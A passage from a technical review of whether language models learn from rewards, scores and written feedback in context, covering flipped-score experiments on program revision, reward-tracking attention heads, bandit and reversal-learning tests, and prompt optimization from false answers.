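The team estimates the effect of reward at about 14% of the effect of showing the attempt. For the worst attempt, ΔLOO differs by 0.058 between the flipped condition and the one without scores, and they divide this by 0.416, the effect of showing the attempt. But a flip replaces a true score with a false one, so it is more natural to compare the flipped condition with the true-score condition. That difference is 0.474 − 0.360 = 0.114, or 27% of 0.416. For the best attempt, the same calculation gives 0.028 out of 0.162, or 17%.

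The comparison between true and flipped scores also isolates the effect of a single label. Flipping changes only the score of the attempt that the formula's second term leaves out, so that term is the same in both conditions and the whole 0.114 comes from the label on that attempt. Deleting the scores changes the other nine entries too, so the 0.058 mixes the effect of that label with those of all the others.

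The replay rates are noisier. In another condition, the team set only the followed attempt's score to zero. For the worst attempt, ΔLOO was 0.3601, the same as with true scores to four decimal places, presumably because the worst attempts had already scored zero and the two prompts were identical. Yet the replay rates were 2.2% and 2.5%. If identical prompts can differ by 0.3 percentage points, the 0.5-point rise after a flip is weak evidence by itself. The 1.4-point change for the best attempt is more convincing, though it shrinks to 0.6 points if the appendix's figure is used.

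These results also help explain why false scores barely changed the performance curves. When the team flipped all ten scores, the model repeated its best attempt in 1.1% of new programs, compared with 3.0% under true scores. This relative drop is large, but it involves only about 2% of new programs. Even if every lost copy had passed all its tests and every replacement had failed them all, the average pass rate would have fallen by only 0.019, which is less than the margins of error of about 0.07 in the performance comparisons. The scores may also affect programs that resemble an earlier attempt without matching it, which the replay rate does not count.

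### Position, repetition and instructions

Position in the prompt had a larger effect on replay than reward did. With the best attempt at the end of the memory, its replay rate rose from 3.0% to 13.2% in the main text, or 14.9% in the appendix. At the beginning, it was 5.5%. Five extra copies of the best attempt raised the rate to 22.8%. (The appendix's discussion attributes the increases at the end and from extra copies to the worst attempt, but its own table shows them for the best.)

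Kwon and colleagues conclude that position matters several times more than reward. That is true of the best attempt's replay rate, but the leave-one-out difference for the worst attempt tells against a general claim:

| Change from true scores in the original order | Change in ΔLOO, worst attempt | Change in ΔLOO, best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Its score flipped | +0.114 | −0.028 |
| Moved to the beginning | +0.122 | +0.030 |
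| Moved to the end | +0.106 | +0.065 |
| Five extra copies | +0.073 | +0.077 |

By this measure, flipping the worst attempt's score matters about as much as moving it to either end.

The position effect also depends on which attempt the team moved. Moving the best attempt to the end of the memory raised its replay rate by about ten points, while moving the worst attempt there raised its rate by less than one. A model that only copied the last thing it saw would have copied both. The model may have favored the best attempt because of its high score, because of its own assessment of the program, or because the program was more natural for it to write. Moving the best attempt to the end and flipping its score would show how much the score contributes, but the team did not try this combination.

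They also tried to discourage copying. Setting every score to zero lowered the memory replay rate from 30.5% to about 27.5%, which they describe as barely a reduction. But 16.3% of programs would have matched without any memory, so copying accounts for only 14.2 points of the original rate, and the zeros removed about a fifth of that. Compared with showing no scores at all, the zeros removed more than a third of the extra copying. Instructing the model to try a "meaningfully different direction" left the rate at about 30%. The instruction also told the model not to imitate "repeated failures", so a model that repeated its successes was arguably complying.

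When the model was asked to write a short thought before writing its program, its replay rate rose to 5.7% for the best attempt and fell to 1.3% for the worst. This suggests that a little reasoning helps the model choose what to copy, although the leave-one-out differences do not show the same improvement. The model may have reasoned about the scores or about the code, and only a version of the experiment with false scores could show which.

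### Attention heads that track reward

Song and colleagues looked for signs of reward inside the model. An attention head is a component of a language model that controls how much each earlier part of the text affects how the model processes a later part. If a model uses rewards, some heads should give more weight to attempts with high rewards, or to attempts with low ones.

The team used Qwen3-32B and 100 creative-writing tasks, with five earlier attempts at each. In one prompt, they labelled each attempt at random with a reward of 1 or 10. In a second prompt, every reward was 1. For each of 2,048 attention heads, they measured how much more attention an attempt received in the first prompt than in the second, then correlated this difference with the random label. They found significant correlations for 597 heads, against about 102 expected by chance. Of these, 249 attended more to attempts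 labelled 10 and 348 more to attempts labelled 1.

Because the labels were random and the attempts identical, the quality of the writing cannot explain the correlations, so the labels did change the model's attention. The changes may be very small, however. With 500 observations per head, a correlation of about 0.09 is statistically significant but accounts for less than 1% of the variation in attention. Heads in the same model also influence each other, so the 597 significant results are not independent.

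The labels 1 and 10 also differ as text, since 10 has an extra digit. Some heads might respond to that difference regardless of what the number stands for. Presenting the same two numbers as page counts or serial numbers would show how many heads respond specifically to reward.

A head may respond strongly to reward without affecting what the model writes, because later parts of the model may not use its output or other heads may cancel it. *reward-lens* (2026) gives a reason for caution from two reward models, a related kind of network that developers use to grade outputs during training. In both, a standard estimate of each component's contribution did not predict which components mattered when researchers intervened on them.

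One would have to disable the heads to find out whether they affect the model's behavior. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) does this while studying how models react to an empty reasoning section in the prompt. It blocks selected heads from attending to that section, leaves everything else unchanged, and compares the result with blocking random sets of heads. In Song's experiment, one could block the heads that track reward from attending to the reward labels. If the model then stopped favoring highly rewarded attempts, and blocking random heads had no such effect, the reward-tracking heads would be part of how the model uses reward.

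### A signal that does affect behavior

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, carried out this kind of causal test with a different method. They looked in Llama 3 70B for a quantity that many RL algorithms use, the temporal difference error:

δ = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the learner's estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. The new situation is s′, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and γ discounts later rewards. The error is positive when things turn out better than expected. Suppose the learner estimates a move at 2, receives no reward for it, and reaches a situation where it estimates the best action at 5. With γ = 1, the error is 0 + 5 − 2 = 3, so the learner raises its estimate of the move.

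In one experiment, the model predicted the moves of simple RL programs that were learning to reach a goal on a five-by-five grid. Its predictions were better when the prompt contained the true rewards than when each reward was randomly +1 or −1. The moves were identical in both prompts, so copying patterns of moves cannot explain the difference.

The team then used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into separate features, to find features that rose and fell with the error. Turning off four of them made the model noticeably worse at predicting the moves, while turning off the features least correlated with the error made little difference. In a second task, where the model had to make two choices in a row to earn a reward, turning off a single feature made its own choices worse.

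This is much better evidence than a correlation would be that a language model can use reward internally. The control could have been stricter, since the features least related to the error may also have been less active, in which case turning them off would change little anyway. The tasks were also very simple, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama performed at about chance in the two-choice task. The finding shows that a large model can process rewards this way when they are informative, but not that it does so when it revises programs it can judge for itself.

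### When words work better than numbers

In ScienceWorld, Kwon and colleagues repeated their accumulating-memory test with the four phrases from "failure" to "success" in place of numbers. With true rewards, the model did about as well with words as with numbers. Flipping the words made it do worse, whereas flipping the numbers had made no visible difference. The team suggests that wording can help a model read rewards. They add that performance under the flipped words did not fall steadily, so the attempts themselves still had a strong influence.

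False verbal labels could hurt performance even though accurate ones didn't help, because a flipped label does harm once the model gives it enough weight to override its own judgement. The model may give more weight to the word "failure" than to a low number.

On the programming tasks, words seem to have had less effect than numbers:

| Reward field, all true | ΔLOO, worst attempt | ΔLOO, best attempt | Replay, worst attempt | Replay, best attempt |
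|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.416 | 0.162 | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Words | 0.404 | 0.151 | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| Numbers | 0.360 | 0.173 | 2.5% | 3.0% |

When the scores are given as words, the results are close to those with no scores. This may be partly because dividing the scores into four bands loses detail.

The two tasks also present their numbers differently. The programming prompt describes the scores as unit-test success rates, so 0.2 and 1.0 are easy to interpret. ScienceWorld's scores are total returns, and the instructions do not state the maximum. A model that reads "71" has to work out from the other scores whether that is good, which it would not have to do with the word "success". If this explanation is right, words help when the numbers are hard to interpret and lose information when the numbers are easy to interpret. Nobody has tested this, but one could flip the words on the programming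 tasks or show ScienceWorld's scores as percentages of the maximum.

Monea and colleagues also gave their inverted feedback in words, and it stopped the models from learning. This fits the idea that models read words more readily than numbers, but their tasks differed in so many other ways that the wording may have had little effect.

### Good compared with what?

Models also seem to judge a reward partly by what else was on offer. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, tested four models on five games with imaginary slot machines. In each game's training phase, the machines appeared in fixed groups, mostly pairs, and after each choice the model saw what every machine in the group paid. Afterwards, it chose between machines from different groups.

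One game had four pairs of machines, with average payouts of $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36. The $18 machine was the better of its pair, and the $21 machine was the worse of its own. A player who had learned the payouts would choose the $21 machine over the $18 one, but a player who had learned only which machine was better in each pair would choose the $18 one.

The models read the reward partly as a number and partly as words. In this game, a perfect player would choose the machine with the better record within its pair 62.5% of the time, and the models did so 72.1% of the time. When the prompt also compared the payouts in words, the figure rose to 92.6%. Across all the games, adding these comparisons raised accuracy on the original groups from 74.6% to 81.5%, but lowered accuracy on new combinations from 77.1% to 73.4%.

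Hayes and colleagues describe this with a weighted average of two values:

v = (1 − ω) · x_abs + ω · x_rel

x_abs is where a payout lies in the range of all payouts so far, and x_rel is where it lies among the payouts in the current round. The best-fitting ω averaged 0.131 with the ordinary prompt and 0.264 with the comparisons.

Even the smaller weight can reverse a choice. Payouts in the game above ran from about $12 to $39, so x_abs is about 0.22 for $18 and 0.33 for $21. The $18 machine usually won its round, giving it an x_rel of 1, while the $21 machine usually lost, giving it 0. At ω = 0.131, the values are

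v($18) = 0.869 × 0.22 + 0.131 ≈ 0.32
v($21) = 0.869 × 0.33 ≈ 0.29

and the model prefers the machine that pays less.

The comparisons also changed the model's internal activity. In Gemma-7b, which had no chatbot training, relative value was significantly related to the activity of 3% of the units in the final hidden layer with the ordinary prompt and 72% with the comparisons. For absolute value, the share fell from 19% to 2%. These are correlations, as with Song's attention heads, but the model's choices also shifted toward relative value. It chose the machine with the better relative record 91% of the time with the comparisons, up from 61%.

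The models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, but one of Kwon's 2026 results fits the pattern. Setting every score in the memory to zero raised the worst programs' leave-one-out difference from 0.360 to 0.407. If those programs had already scored zero, their own labels did not change, so a zero apparently discourages copying less when every other attempt also has one.

Models may also compare rewards with a standard learned in training. In *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026), models chose repeatedly among three options whose average rewards were 75, 50 and 25 in one condition and −25, −50 and −75 in another. The second set is the first with 100 subtracted from each reward, so the best option and the differences between options are the same. The models still tried more of the options when the rewards were negative.

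The team tested the effects of the reward's sign and size by choosing the model's first option for it and assigning a reward between −2 and 2, in steps of 0.1. They recorded whether the model switched to another option on its next turn. OLMo-3.1-32B and Qwen3-32B switched much more often after a negative reward, but the size of the reward had no consistent effect. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the effect of the sign appeared in only one version of the task. The experiment used 20 runs for each setting, so it could have missed modest effects of size.

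In this test, the minus sign worked much like a word for "bad". Changing rewards in an experiment can therefore affect a model through their signs as well as their order and overall level.

### Separating the number from its meaning

A model that prefers attempts with high scores might interpret a high score as success, or it might favor any text next to a large number, because large numbers usually accompany good things in its training data. An ordinary flip cannot distinguish these explanations, because it changes the scores but not the rule that higher is better.

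Some prompts add to the problem by tying the score to position. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), a model improves instructions by looking at earlier ones and their scores. The model is told that higher scores mean better quality, and the prompt lists the instructions from worst to best. The best one is always last, which is where Kwon's team found the strongest copying of good attempts.

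The closest existing test of whether models follow a scale's direction looks at numbers they write rather than numbers they read. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) has language models grade text from 1 to 5, then reverses the scale so that 1 is the best grade. A model that follows the scale's meaning should change its number to give the same verdict, while one that goes by the number alone should keep it and so give a different verdict. The test covers seven models and subtracts the disagreement that arises anyway when a model grades the same text twice.

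No published study seems to do the same with rewards that a model reads in its context. The experiment would need four conditions:

| | Prompt states "higher is better" | Prompt states "lower is better" |
|---|---|---|
| True numbers | Best attempt marked as best | Best attempt marked as worst |
| Flipped numbers | Best attempt marked as worst | Best attempt marked as best |

A model that follows the meaning of the scores should repeat the best attempt more often in the top-left and bottom-right conditions. A model that favors large numbers should do so in both conditions in the top row. If the scores have no effect, all four conditions should give the same result.

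The design also works when a model does some of each. Suppose the replay rate of the best attempt is 3.0% and 2.4% in the top row and 1.6% and 2.2% in the bottom row. (The 3.0% and 1.6% are Kwon's figures for a single flipped score, and the other two are invented.) The effect of the number is the average of the top row minus the average of the bottom row:

(3.0 + 2.4)/2 − (1.6 + 2.2)/2 = 0.8 points

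The effect of the meaning is the average of the two conditions that mark the best attempt correctly, minus the average of the two that don't:

(3.0 + 2.2)/2 − (2.4 + 1.6)/2 = 0.6 points

The two effects add up to 1.4 points, the difference between 3.0% and 1.6% that an ordinary flip would show. That total alone is not enough to work out how much of the difference comes from the number and how much from the meaning.

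A second version of the test could change the word "reward" to "cost", which reverses the meaning of the scores without an explicit rule. A third could replace the scores with arbitrary symbols and a key, such as "blue means that every test passed". Like "foo" and "bar" in the label studies, these symbols would have no usual association with success. In every version, the experimenter should separately ask the model which attempt the scores rank highest. If the model answers correctly but still copies the other attempts just as often, it can read the reward and is not acting on it.

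## Do models follow reward when nothing else can guide them?

A model that revises a program can judge the code for itself, so it may have little need for the score. In a bandit task, it can't judge the options without the rewards. The player repeatedly chooses among options such as buttons or slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), each of which gives rewards at its own unknown rate. A button's color doesn't indicate how often it gives a reward, so a player who ignores the rewards can't expect to beat chance. Most of the larger language models do follow reward on these tasks, but they often try too few options and can be slow to leave one that has stopped giving rewards.

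### False records and real reversals

One way to make the rewards in a bandit task misleading is to flip the recorded rewards while leaving each option's actual chance of winning unchanged. If one option wins 75% of the time and the other 25%, a player who trusts the flipped record will settle on the worse option and win about 25% of the time, while a player who ignores the record will win about 50%.

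The other way is to swap the real payoffs partway through the game. The record stays accurate, but its older entries describe payoffs that no longer apply. Psychologists call this reversal learning and use it to study how people and animals adapt. Like a flip, a reversal tests whether reward matters at all, but it also tests how quickly new rewards outweigh old ones.

To see how fast a player should switch, suppose option A pays 80% of the time and option B 20%, and then they swap. In a standard model of learning, the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the player keeps an estimate V of each option's payout and updates it after choosing that option:

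V ← V + α(r − V)

Here r is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the learning rate α sets how far one outcome moves the estimate. The table shows a player who keeps choosing A and losing.

| Losses in a row on A | Estimate for A if α = 0.5 | Estimate for A if α = 0.1 | Probability of a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 17% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 46% |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 77% |

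The last column is for a player who knows the two rates and starts out 95% sure that A is still better. A loss on A is four times as likely after a swap as before it, so each one multiplies the odds of a swap by four. If the estimate for B is 0.20, the player with α = 0.5 switches after the third loss, as does the player who calculates the odds. With α = 0.1, it takes 14 losses in a row. (A still pays one time in five after the swap, so wins interrupt the losing run, and the player with α = 0.5 needs about four turns on average.)

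A player who believes that payoffs never change should switch much more slowly. After 40 wins in 50 turns on A, the overall average would take another 50 turns at the new rate to fall to one half. Slow switching therefore counts against a model only if the model had some reason to expect a change.

### Copying the most frequent choice

A small enough model can copy earlier choices instead of following reward, even when nothing else can guide it. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemma2 models on a game with ten coloured buttons. They started with histories of 2 to 10 random presses and their rewards, repeated the last press up to 100 more times, and recorded the probability that the model would choose each button next.

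Schmied and colleagues called a choice "frequent" if it was the most common button in the history and "greedy" if it was the best-paying one so far. A button that was both counted as greedy, so a model that made a frequent choice always passed over a better-paying button shown in the prompt. The Gemma2 model with 2 billion weights made the frequent choice 96% of the time, and it became more certain as the repetitions increased. The 27-billion-weight model made the frequent choice 14% of the time, and repetition made it less certain.

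A hundred repetitions is extreme, but the 2B model made the frequent choice about 70% of the time even with ten or fewer. This is much clearer evidence of copying regardless of reward than the programming experiments, because the model had no code to judge and no reason to prefer the repeated button. It also shows how much a model's size can affect whether it follows reward. The open models that Kwon and colleagues tested, with 4 to 9 billion weights, are between these two in size.

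The 27B model mostly made greedy choices instead. Greediness is a weakness in a bandit player, but it requires using the rewards, so in this respect the larger model passed the test and the smaller one failed. The larger model still had trouble finding the best button. Over 50 turns it tried an average of 6.5 of the ten buttons when it wrote out its reasoning, and about 2.5 when it didn't. If the best button is as likely as any other to go untried, a player who tries 6.5 buttons on average misses it in 35% of games. When a program made the model try every button first, it did nearly as well as UCB, a standard bandit algorithm that favors options with a high average payout or few tries.

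A model can process its rewards correctly and still not act on the result. In another test, the 27B model had to work through the UCB calculation before choosing. It identified the right button nearly nine times out of ten, but in about 64% of those cases it instead pressed the best button it had already tried.

Even the names of the buttons had some influence on how the 27B model explored, although they gave it no information about payoffs. When the options were numbers instead of colours, it tried almost nine of the ten.

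### Stubborn choices between two planets

In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 choose between Planet X and Planet Y for 100 turns. When both planets gave a reward 25% of the time, people divided their choices evenly, but the models usually settled on one planet. With the least random settings, they chose the same planet at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of games. Staying with one planet doesn't lower the expected reward when both are equally good, but it shows how an early run of luck can fix a model's behavior.

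When X paid 75% and Y paid 25%, the models chose X 95% to 98% of the time under the same settings. This alone proves little, because they almost always chose X on the first turn. But when the payoffs were equal, they chose X only about 50% to 61% of the time in settings with low or moderate randomness, so the higher payout must account for most of the difference.

Wang and colleagues criticize the models for rarely checking Y again. DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched after only 1% to 2% of their losses. Yet at their best settings, the models earned about 73 or 74 rewards per game, and a player who knew the payoffs would have averaged 75. Their rigidity would lose them many rewards only if the payoffs changed.

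### When the better option changes

*Reflection-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a set of psychological tasks that first appeared in 2024, included an early reversal test. One option gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these rates swapped after 20 turns. The lowest-scoring of the 16 models stuck with their old choice, while the higher-scoring ones adapted. Most models tended to stay after a win and switch after a loss.

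Li and colleagues also tried a game in which one option always gave a reward, the other never did, and the two swapped every two turns. No model learned the pattern. A player who stays after every win and switches after every loss always switches one turn late in this game and wins half the time. Its total reward is therefore the same as a guesser's, even though its choices depend entirely on reward.

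Training a model on human choices does not necessarily make it more adaptable. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on people's responses in 160 experiments. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) gave it 80/20 payoffs that swapped after 50 turns. Over 32 runs, Centaur shifted only weakly towards the newly better option, and the runs varied widely. In some it never switched, and in others it chose the two options about equally often. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model it was based on switched more clearly.

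Centaur was nevertheless better than Llama at predicting the choices of a simulated learner on this task. Namazova and colleagues point out that a program that usually repeats the last choice can predict an adaptive player fairly well, because it errs mainly at the switch. The same program would never adapt if it played by itself. Centaur may have learned something similar from its human data, which would explain why it predicted well but played badly.

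The most informative recent test comes from *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (2026), by the same three researchers as the study of rigidity. They tested DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 in games of 250 turns. The prompt warned that the better planet might change several times. The payoffs moved among 80/20, 50/50 and 20/80, either in a fixed cycle or in random order. They changed once 7 of the player's last 10 choices matched a target option (normally the better one), or after 16 turns at the latest.

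| Player | Order of changes | Switched after a loss | Turns spent on the old option | Wins out of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fixed | 3.5% | 19.6 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Random | 3.8% | 27.4 | 118 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Fixed | 23.5% | 7.2 | 126 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Random | 21.0% | 10.1 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | Fixed | 24.1% | 7.3 | 120 |
| GPT-5.2 | Random | 20.9% | 10.9 | 131 |
| People (reference data) | – | 49.5% | 2.9 | 137 |

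If rewards had no effect on a model's choices, it would switch equally often after wins and losses. All three models switched after fewer than 7% of their wins. Gemini and GPT-5.2 switched after 21% to 24% of their losses, so rewards did affect their choices. DeepSeek's two rates may be about the same, so there is little sign that the latest outcome affected its choices.

Wang and colleagues treat the low rate of switching after losses as a sign of rigidity. I think it is a poor measure, because a single loss is weak evidence when even the better option loses a fifth of the time. People switched after half of their losses, which is probably too often, and won hardly more than Gemini did with random changes. The number of turns spent on the old option is better evidence. Gemini and GPT-5.2 took 7 to 11 turns to leave it, compared with about 3 for people and 4 in the worked example. (DeepSeek's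 averages are longer than the 16-turn limit between changes, so the count must have run on into later stages of the game.)

As in Li's two-turn game, a score at or below chance doesn't show that a model ignores reward. The two options' chances of winning always add up to 100%, so random guessing would average 125 wins, and GPT-5.2 won fewer than that with the fixed order. But the game changes soon after a player finds the better option, so a player who follows reward with a delay is often acting on outdated information.

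Weak learning from losses has some precedent. In *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters*, Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues found that language models learned more from better-than-expected outcomes than from worse-than-expected ones. The difference disappeared when the task did not present the choices as the model's own. Not every model learns less from losses, though. When Wang's team fitted separate learning rates for wins and losses, with the fixed order, DeepSeek's rates were 0.42 for wins and 0.03 for losses, but Gemini's were almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.26.

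Language models can adapt much faster in other tasks. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) describes a task in which a hidden change reverses the right responses to a whole set of stimuli. In the sessions where players inferred the change, after one error models got about 80% of the next responses right, and people over 90%. Copying old responses would have given the wrong answers, so the models must have used the feedback. A single error must also have been nearly conclusive evidence of a change, unlike a loss in an 80/20 game. In the other sessions, both people and models learned gradually.

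The one-letter reply limit in the planet games may also have slowed switching, since written reasoning greatly increased how many buttons Gemma2 tried. Harris and Slivkins (2026) tested exploring and exploiting separately in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* and found reasoning models the most promising. The old record, which stays in the prompt after the payoffs change, may slow switching too. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) recommends comparing ways of managing memory. One could test the record's effect in a planet game by showing the model only its last ten turns. If it then switched sooner, the old entries would be part of the cause.

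### Networks trained to learn from reward

Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can learn from reward in context when trained to do so. If they couldn't, a language model's failure to respond to reward would be hard to interpret. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran ordinary RL programs on many tasks and saved each program's full learning history. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from the history before it. Because the programs improved over time, the transformer had to learn how they improved. Its weights stayed fixed after training.

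One of their tests used a ten-armed bandit. During training, the rewards favored the odd-numbered arms 95% of the time, and in the test they favored the even-numbered arms 95% of the time. The network's prior favored the wrong arms, and only reward could correct it. The network did nearly as well as UCB, the algorithm whose histories it had learned from.

Laskin and colleagues also trained a network of the same design only on records of expert play. These records included rewards but no examples of a player learning, and the network failed the bandit test. In a second task, both networks were given the history of another player, sometimes a poor one, and had to find an invisible goal in a room. The expert-trained network improved slightly at first and then stayed near that player's level, while the other kept improving until its performance was close to the best possible. Tests with false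 rewards are meant to detect this difference between imitation and reinforcement learning.

In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a small transformer to find hidden rewards in grids and branching mazes. In a new grid, the model headed for the goal almost perfectly once a single reward had appeared in its context. It often took shortcuts that were not in that context, so copying cannot explain them.

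They also removed the rewards and examined the network's internal map of its surroundings. The map barely changed in grids and changed more in mazes. The network learned the layout from the history but still needed the reward to locate the goal. In a programming task, by contrast, the description already states the goal, so the reward may add much less.

In *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, Liang and Lai (2026) give explicit weights that make a simplified transformer block carry out two standard RL methods, SARSA and actor-critic. They also prove that training the block to mimic a teacher leads to such weights if training starts close enough to them and the tasks are varied enough. In their experiments, networks trained on small random tasks recovered the predicted structure and performed well on new tasks.

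So the architecture allows learning from reward in context but doesn't guarantee it. Laskin's two networks had the same design, but only the one trained on learning histories kept improving. Ordinary language models learn mostly from text, where continuing a pattern is usually the right prediction and records of trial and error with scores are presumably rare. Later training may strengthen their use of reward, and training on bandits can do so. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on bandits outperformed models without such training. But none of this shows what a particular model has learned by the time someone gives it a list of attempts and scores.

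Experimenters could also check the tests themselves by giving Laskin's two networks the same history with true, flipped and random rewards. A good test should show a large effect on the network that learns from reward and little effect on the one that imitates. If a test could not distinguish the two, a null result from a language model would be weak evidence that the model ignores reward.

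## Does false feedback matter when it comes as criticism, correction or a written lesson?

The evidence is mixed on whether false written feedback does harm. One might expect it to do more harm than a false score, because it can name a mistake, supply an answer or recommend another approach, while a reward of 0.4 shows that a program fails more than half of its tests but not which line to change. GPT-4 did as well with false criticism as with true criticism, and the prompts Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from wrong answers were about as good as those it wrote from right ones. But lessons written after an unlucky failure led several recent models to abandon a reliable tool.

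### Criticism that made little difference

An early test used graph coloring, a puzzle in which each point in a network gets one of a few colors and no two connected points may share a color. In *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) gave 100 of these puzzles to GPT-4, which solved 16% on its first try. They then let it try again up to 15 times, with its earlier answers and the feedback on them in the context. After each answer, a simple program checked the coloring and stopped the run if it was right. Otherwise it gave one of three kinds of feedback: that the answer was wrong, the first pair of connected points that shared a color, or every such pair. GPT-4 solved nearly 40% with each kind of feedback. It also solved 40% when it wrote 15 independent answers and the program picked out any correct one.

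In another version, GPT-4 criticized its own answers, and much of the criticism was false. It often objected that two points shared a color when they weren't connected. It hardly ever accepted a correct coloring, so it kept revising and ended with a correct answer in only one of 100 runs. It had produced a correct coloring at some stage in 40 of those runs, so the success rate would have been 40% if the program had decided when to stop and GPT-4 had still written the criticism. False criticism was therefore no worse than accurate criticism, but accurate criticism had not clearly helped either.

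Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, extended the test to the Game of 24 and to planning. In Blocksworld, the model has to plan a series of moves that stacks blocks in a given arrangement. Mystery Blocksworld has the same rules but gives the actions and conditions unrelated names, such as "succumb" and "pain". The table shows the percentage of 100 problems that GPT-4 solved on each task:

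| Task | One try | Told only "wrong" | Told the first error | Told all errors | 15 independent tries | 25 independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 36 | 38 | – | 28 | 42 |
| Graph coloring | 16 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

More detail made no clear difference on three of the four tasks. But with 100 problems per condition, two success rates near 40% can differ by about 13 points by chance, so the tests could have missed a modest benefit. Each run also ends at the first success, so every attempt in the context is marked "wrong", and the model can't tell from these verdicts which attempt to build on.

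Blocksworld is an exception. Naming the first error raised GPT-4's success rate from 60% to 87%, a difference of more than four standard errors, while 25 independent tries reached only 72%. The same kind of information did not have this effect in the Mystery version. The two versions have the same rules, so GPT-4 could apparently use a correction only when it already understood the task well enough.

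Newer models can use corrections very well. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models writing tasks with strict rules, such as an exact word count or required words in set positions. A program reported every remaining violation, and the model could revise up to eight times. On average, GPT-5.6 Sol met all the rules in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, but Qwen3 1.7B in only 17.4%. Size alone did not determine the result, since Llama 3.1 8B reached 75.8% and Qwen3 32B only 56.0%.

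These figures don't show how much the detail contributed, because a model may also improve just by having eight more tries. In another, more informative experiment, Jiang and colleagues kept each draft the same and changed the target length, and with it the number of words that the feedback asked the model to add or cut. Gemma 2 9B followed these requests fairly closely, but Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the length unchanged, whether asked to cut 10 words or add 20. So the content of feedback can steer a revision, at least in some models. *RefineBench* (2025) also reports that more detail about what to fix substantially improves revisions.

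All of this feedback was accurate. A stricter test would be to tell a model to cut ten words from a draft that is already ten words short, since few models can easily judge an exact length.

### Prompts rewritten from wrong answers

Corrections can also change the instructions a model works from. In automatic prompt optimization, a model answers some questions, sees the right answers, and rewrites its own prompt to do better. Some researchers call the written feedback a "textual gradient", after the gradient that shows how to change a network's weights. If the analogy holds, presenting wrong answers as correct should make the prompt worse, just as flipped rewards make a policy worse when RL changes the weights.

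Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each round had four steps:

1. The model answers three training questions.
2. A program puts each answer beside the supposedly correct one.
3. The model describes how its answers should change, and then how the prompt should change to bring that about.
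4. The model rewrites the prompt.

Ten rounds covered 30 training questions, and the researchers then tested the final prompt on new ones. They also ran a one-step version, in which the model rewrites the prompt directly from the comparison. In the false condition, they replaced every correct answer with another:

| Dataset | Task | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Expert-level science questions with several options | The next option in the list |
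| Web of Lies | Work out which of three characters tell the truth | A random answer |
| Multistep Arithmetic | Calculate with invented operators | The right number plus a random integer from −10 to 10 |

Wrong answers caused no significant loss on any dataset. In the four-step version, the p-values were 0.25 on GPQA, 0.26 on Web of Lies and 0.23 on Multistep Arithmetic. Leaving the answers out caused a significant loss only on Web of Lies, with p below 0.0001 in the four-step version and about 0.002 in the one-step version.

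Melcer and colleagues think the rewritten prompts mostly improved the format of the answers and the general approach. For example, a prompt might include advice to reason step by step or to keep answers within the length limit. The model can work out such advice from its own answers even if the supposed corrections are wrong.

Their explanation also suggests why a wrong answer could be better than none on Web of Lies. The model too often concluded that a character's honesty was "unknown". A random answer for three characters will usually include a definite verdict, so even if it is wrong, it gives the model a reason to avoid "unknown" that it would not have without an answer.

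In one run, false feedback helped. Another instance of the model graded the answers, and its feedback included the false claim that a puzzle had a definite solution for all three characters, when one was undetermined. The rewritten prompt then warned the model, in capital letters, never to accept "unknown" prematurely, because the puzzles always had definite answers. Some puzzles don't, but "unknown" is rarely right, so the warning raised accuracy.

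The model learned little from any particular answer, right or wrong, so falsifying the answers was unlikely to do much damage. After ten passes through the same 30 questions, it had not learned the false answers. With true answers, its accuracy on the training questions was about the same after ten passes as after one.

This is good evidence against the kind of collapse the gradient analogy predicts, but not against moderate harm. Melcer and colleagues ran each main condition 30 times. This gave each comparison a 79% chance of detecting a large effect, which they define as 0.8 standard deviations. For an effect of 0.5 standard deviations, the chance would be only about 36%.

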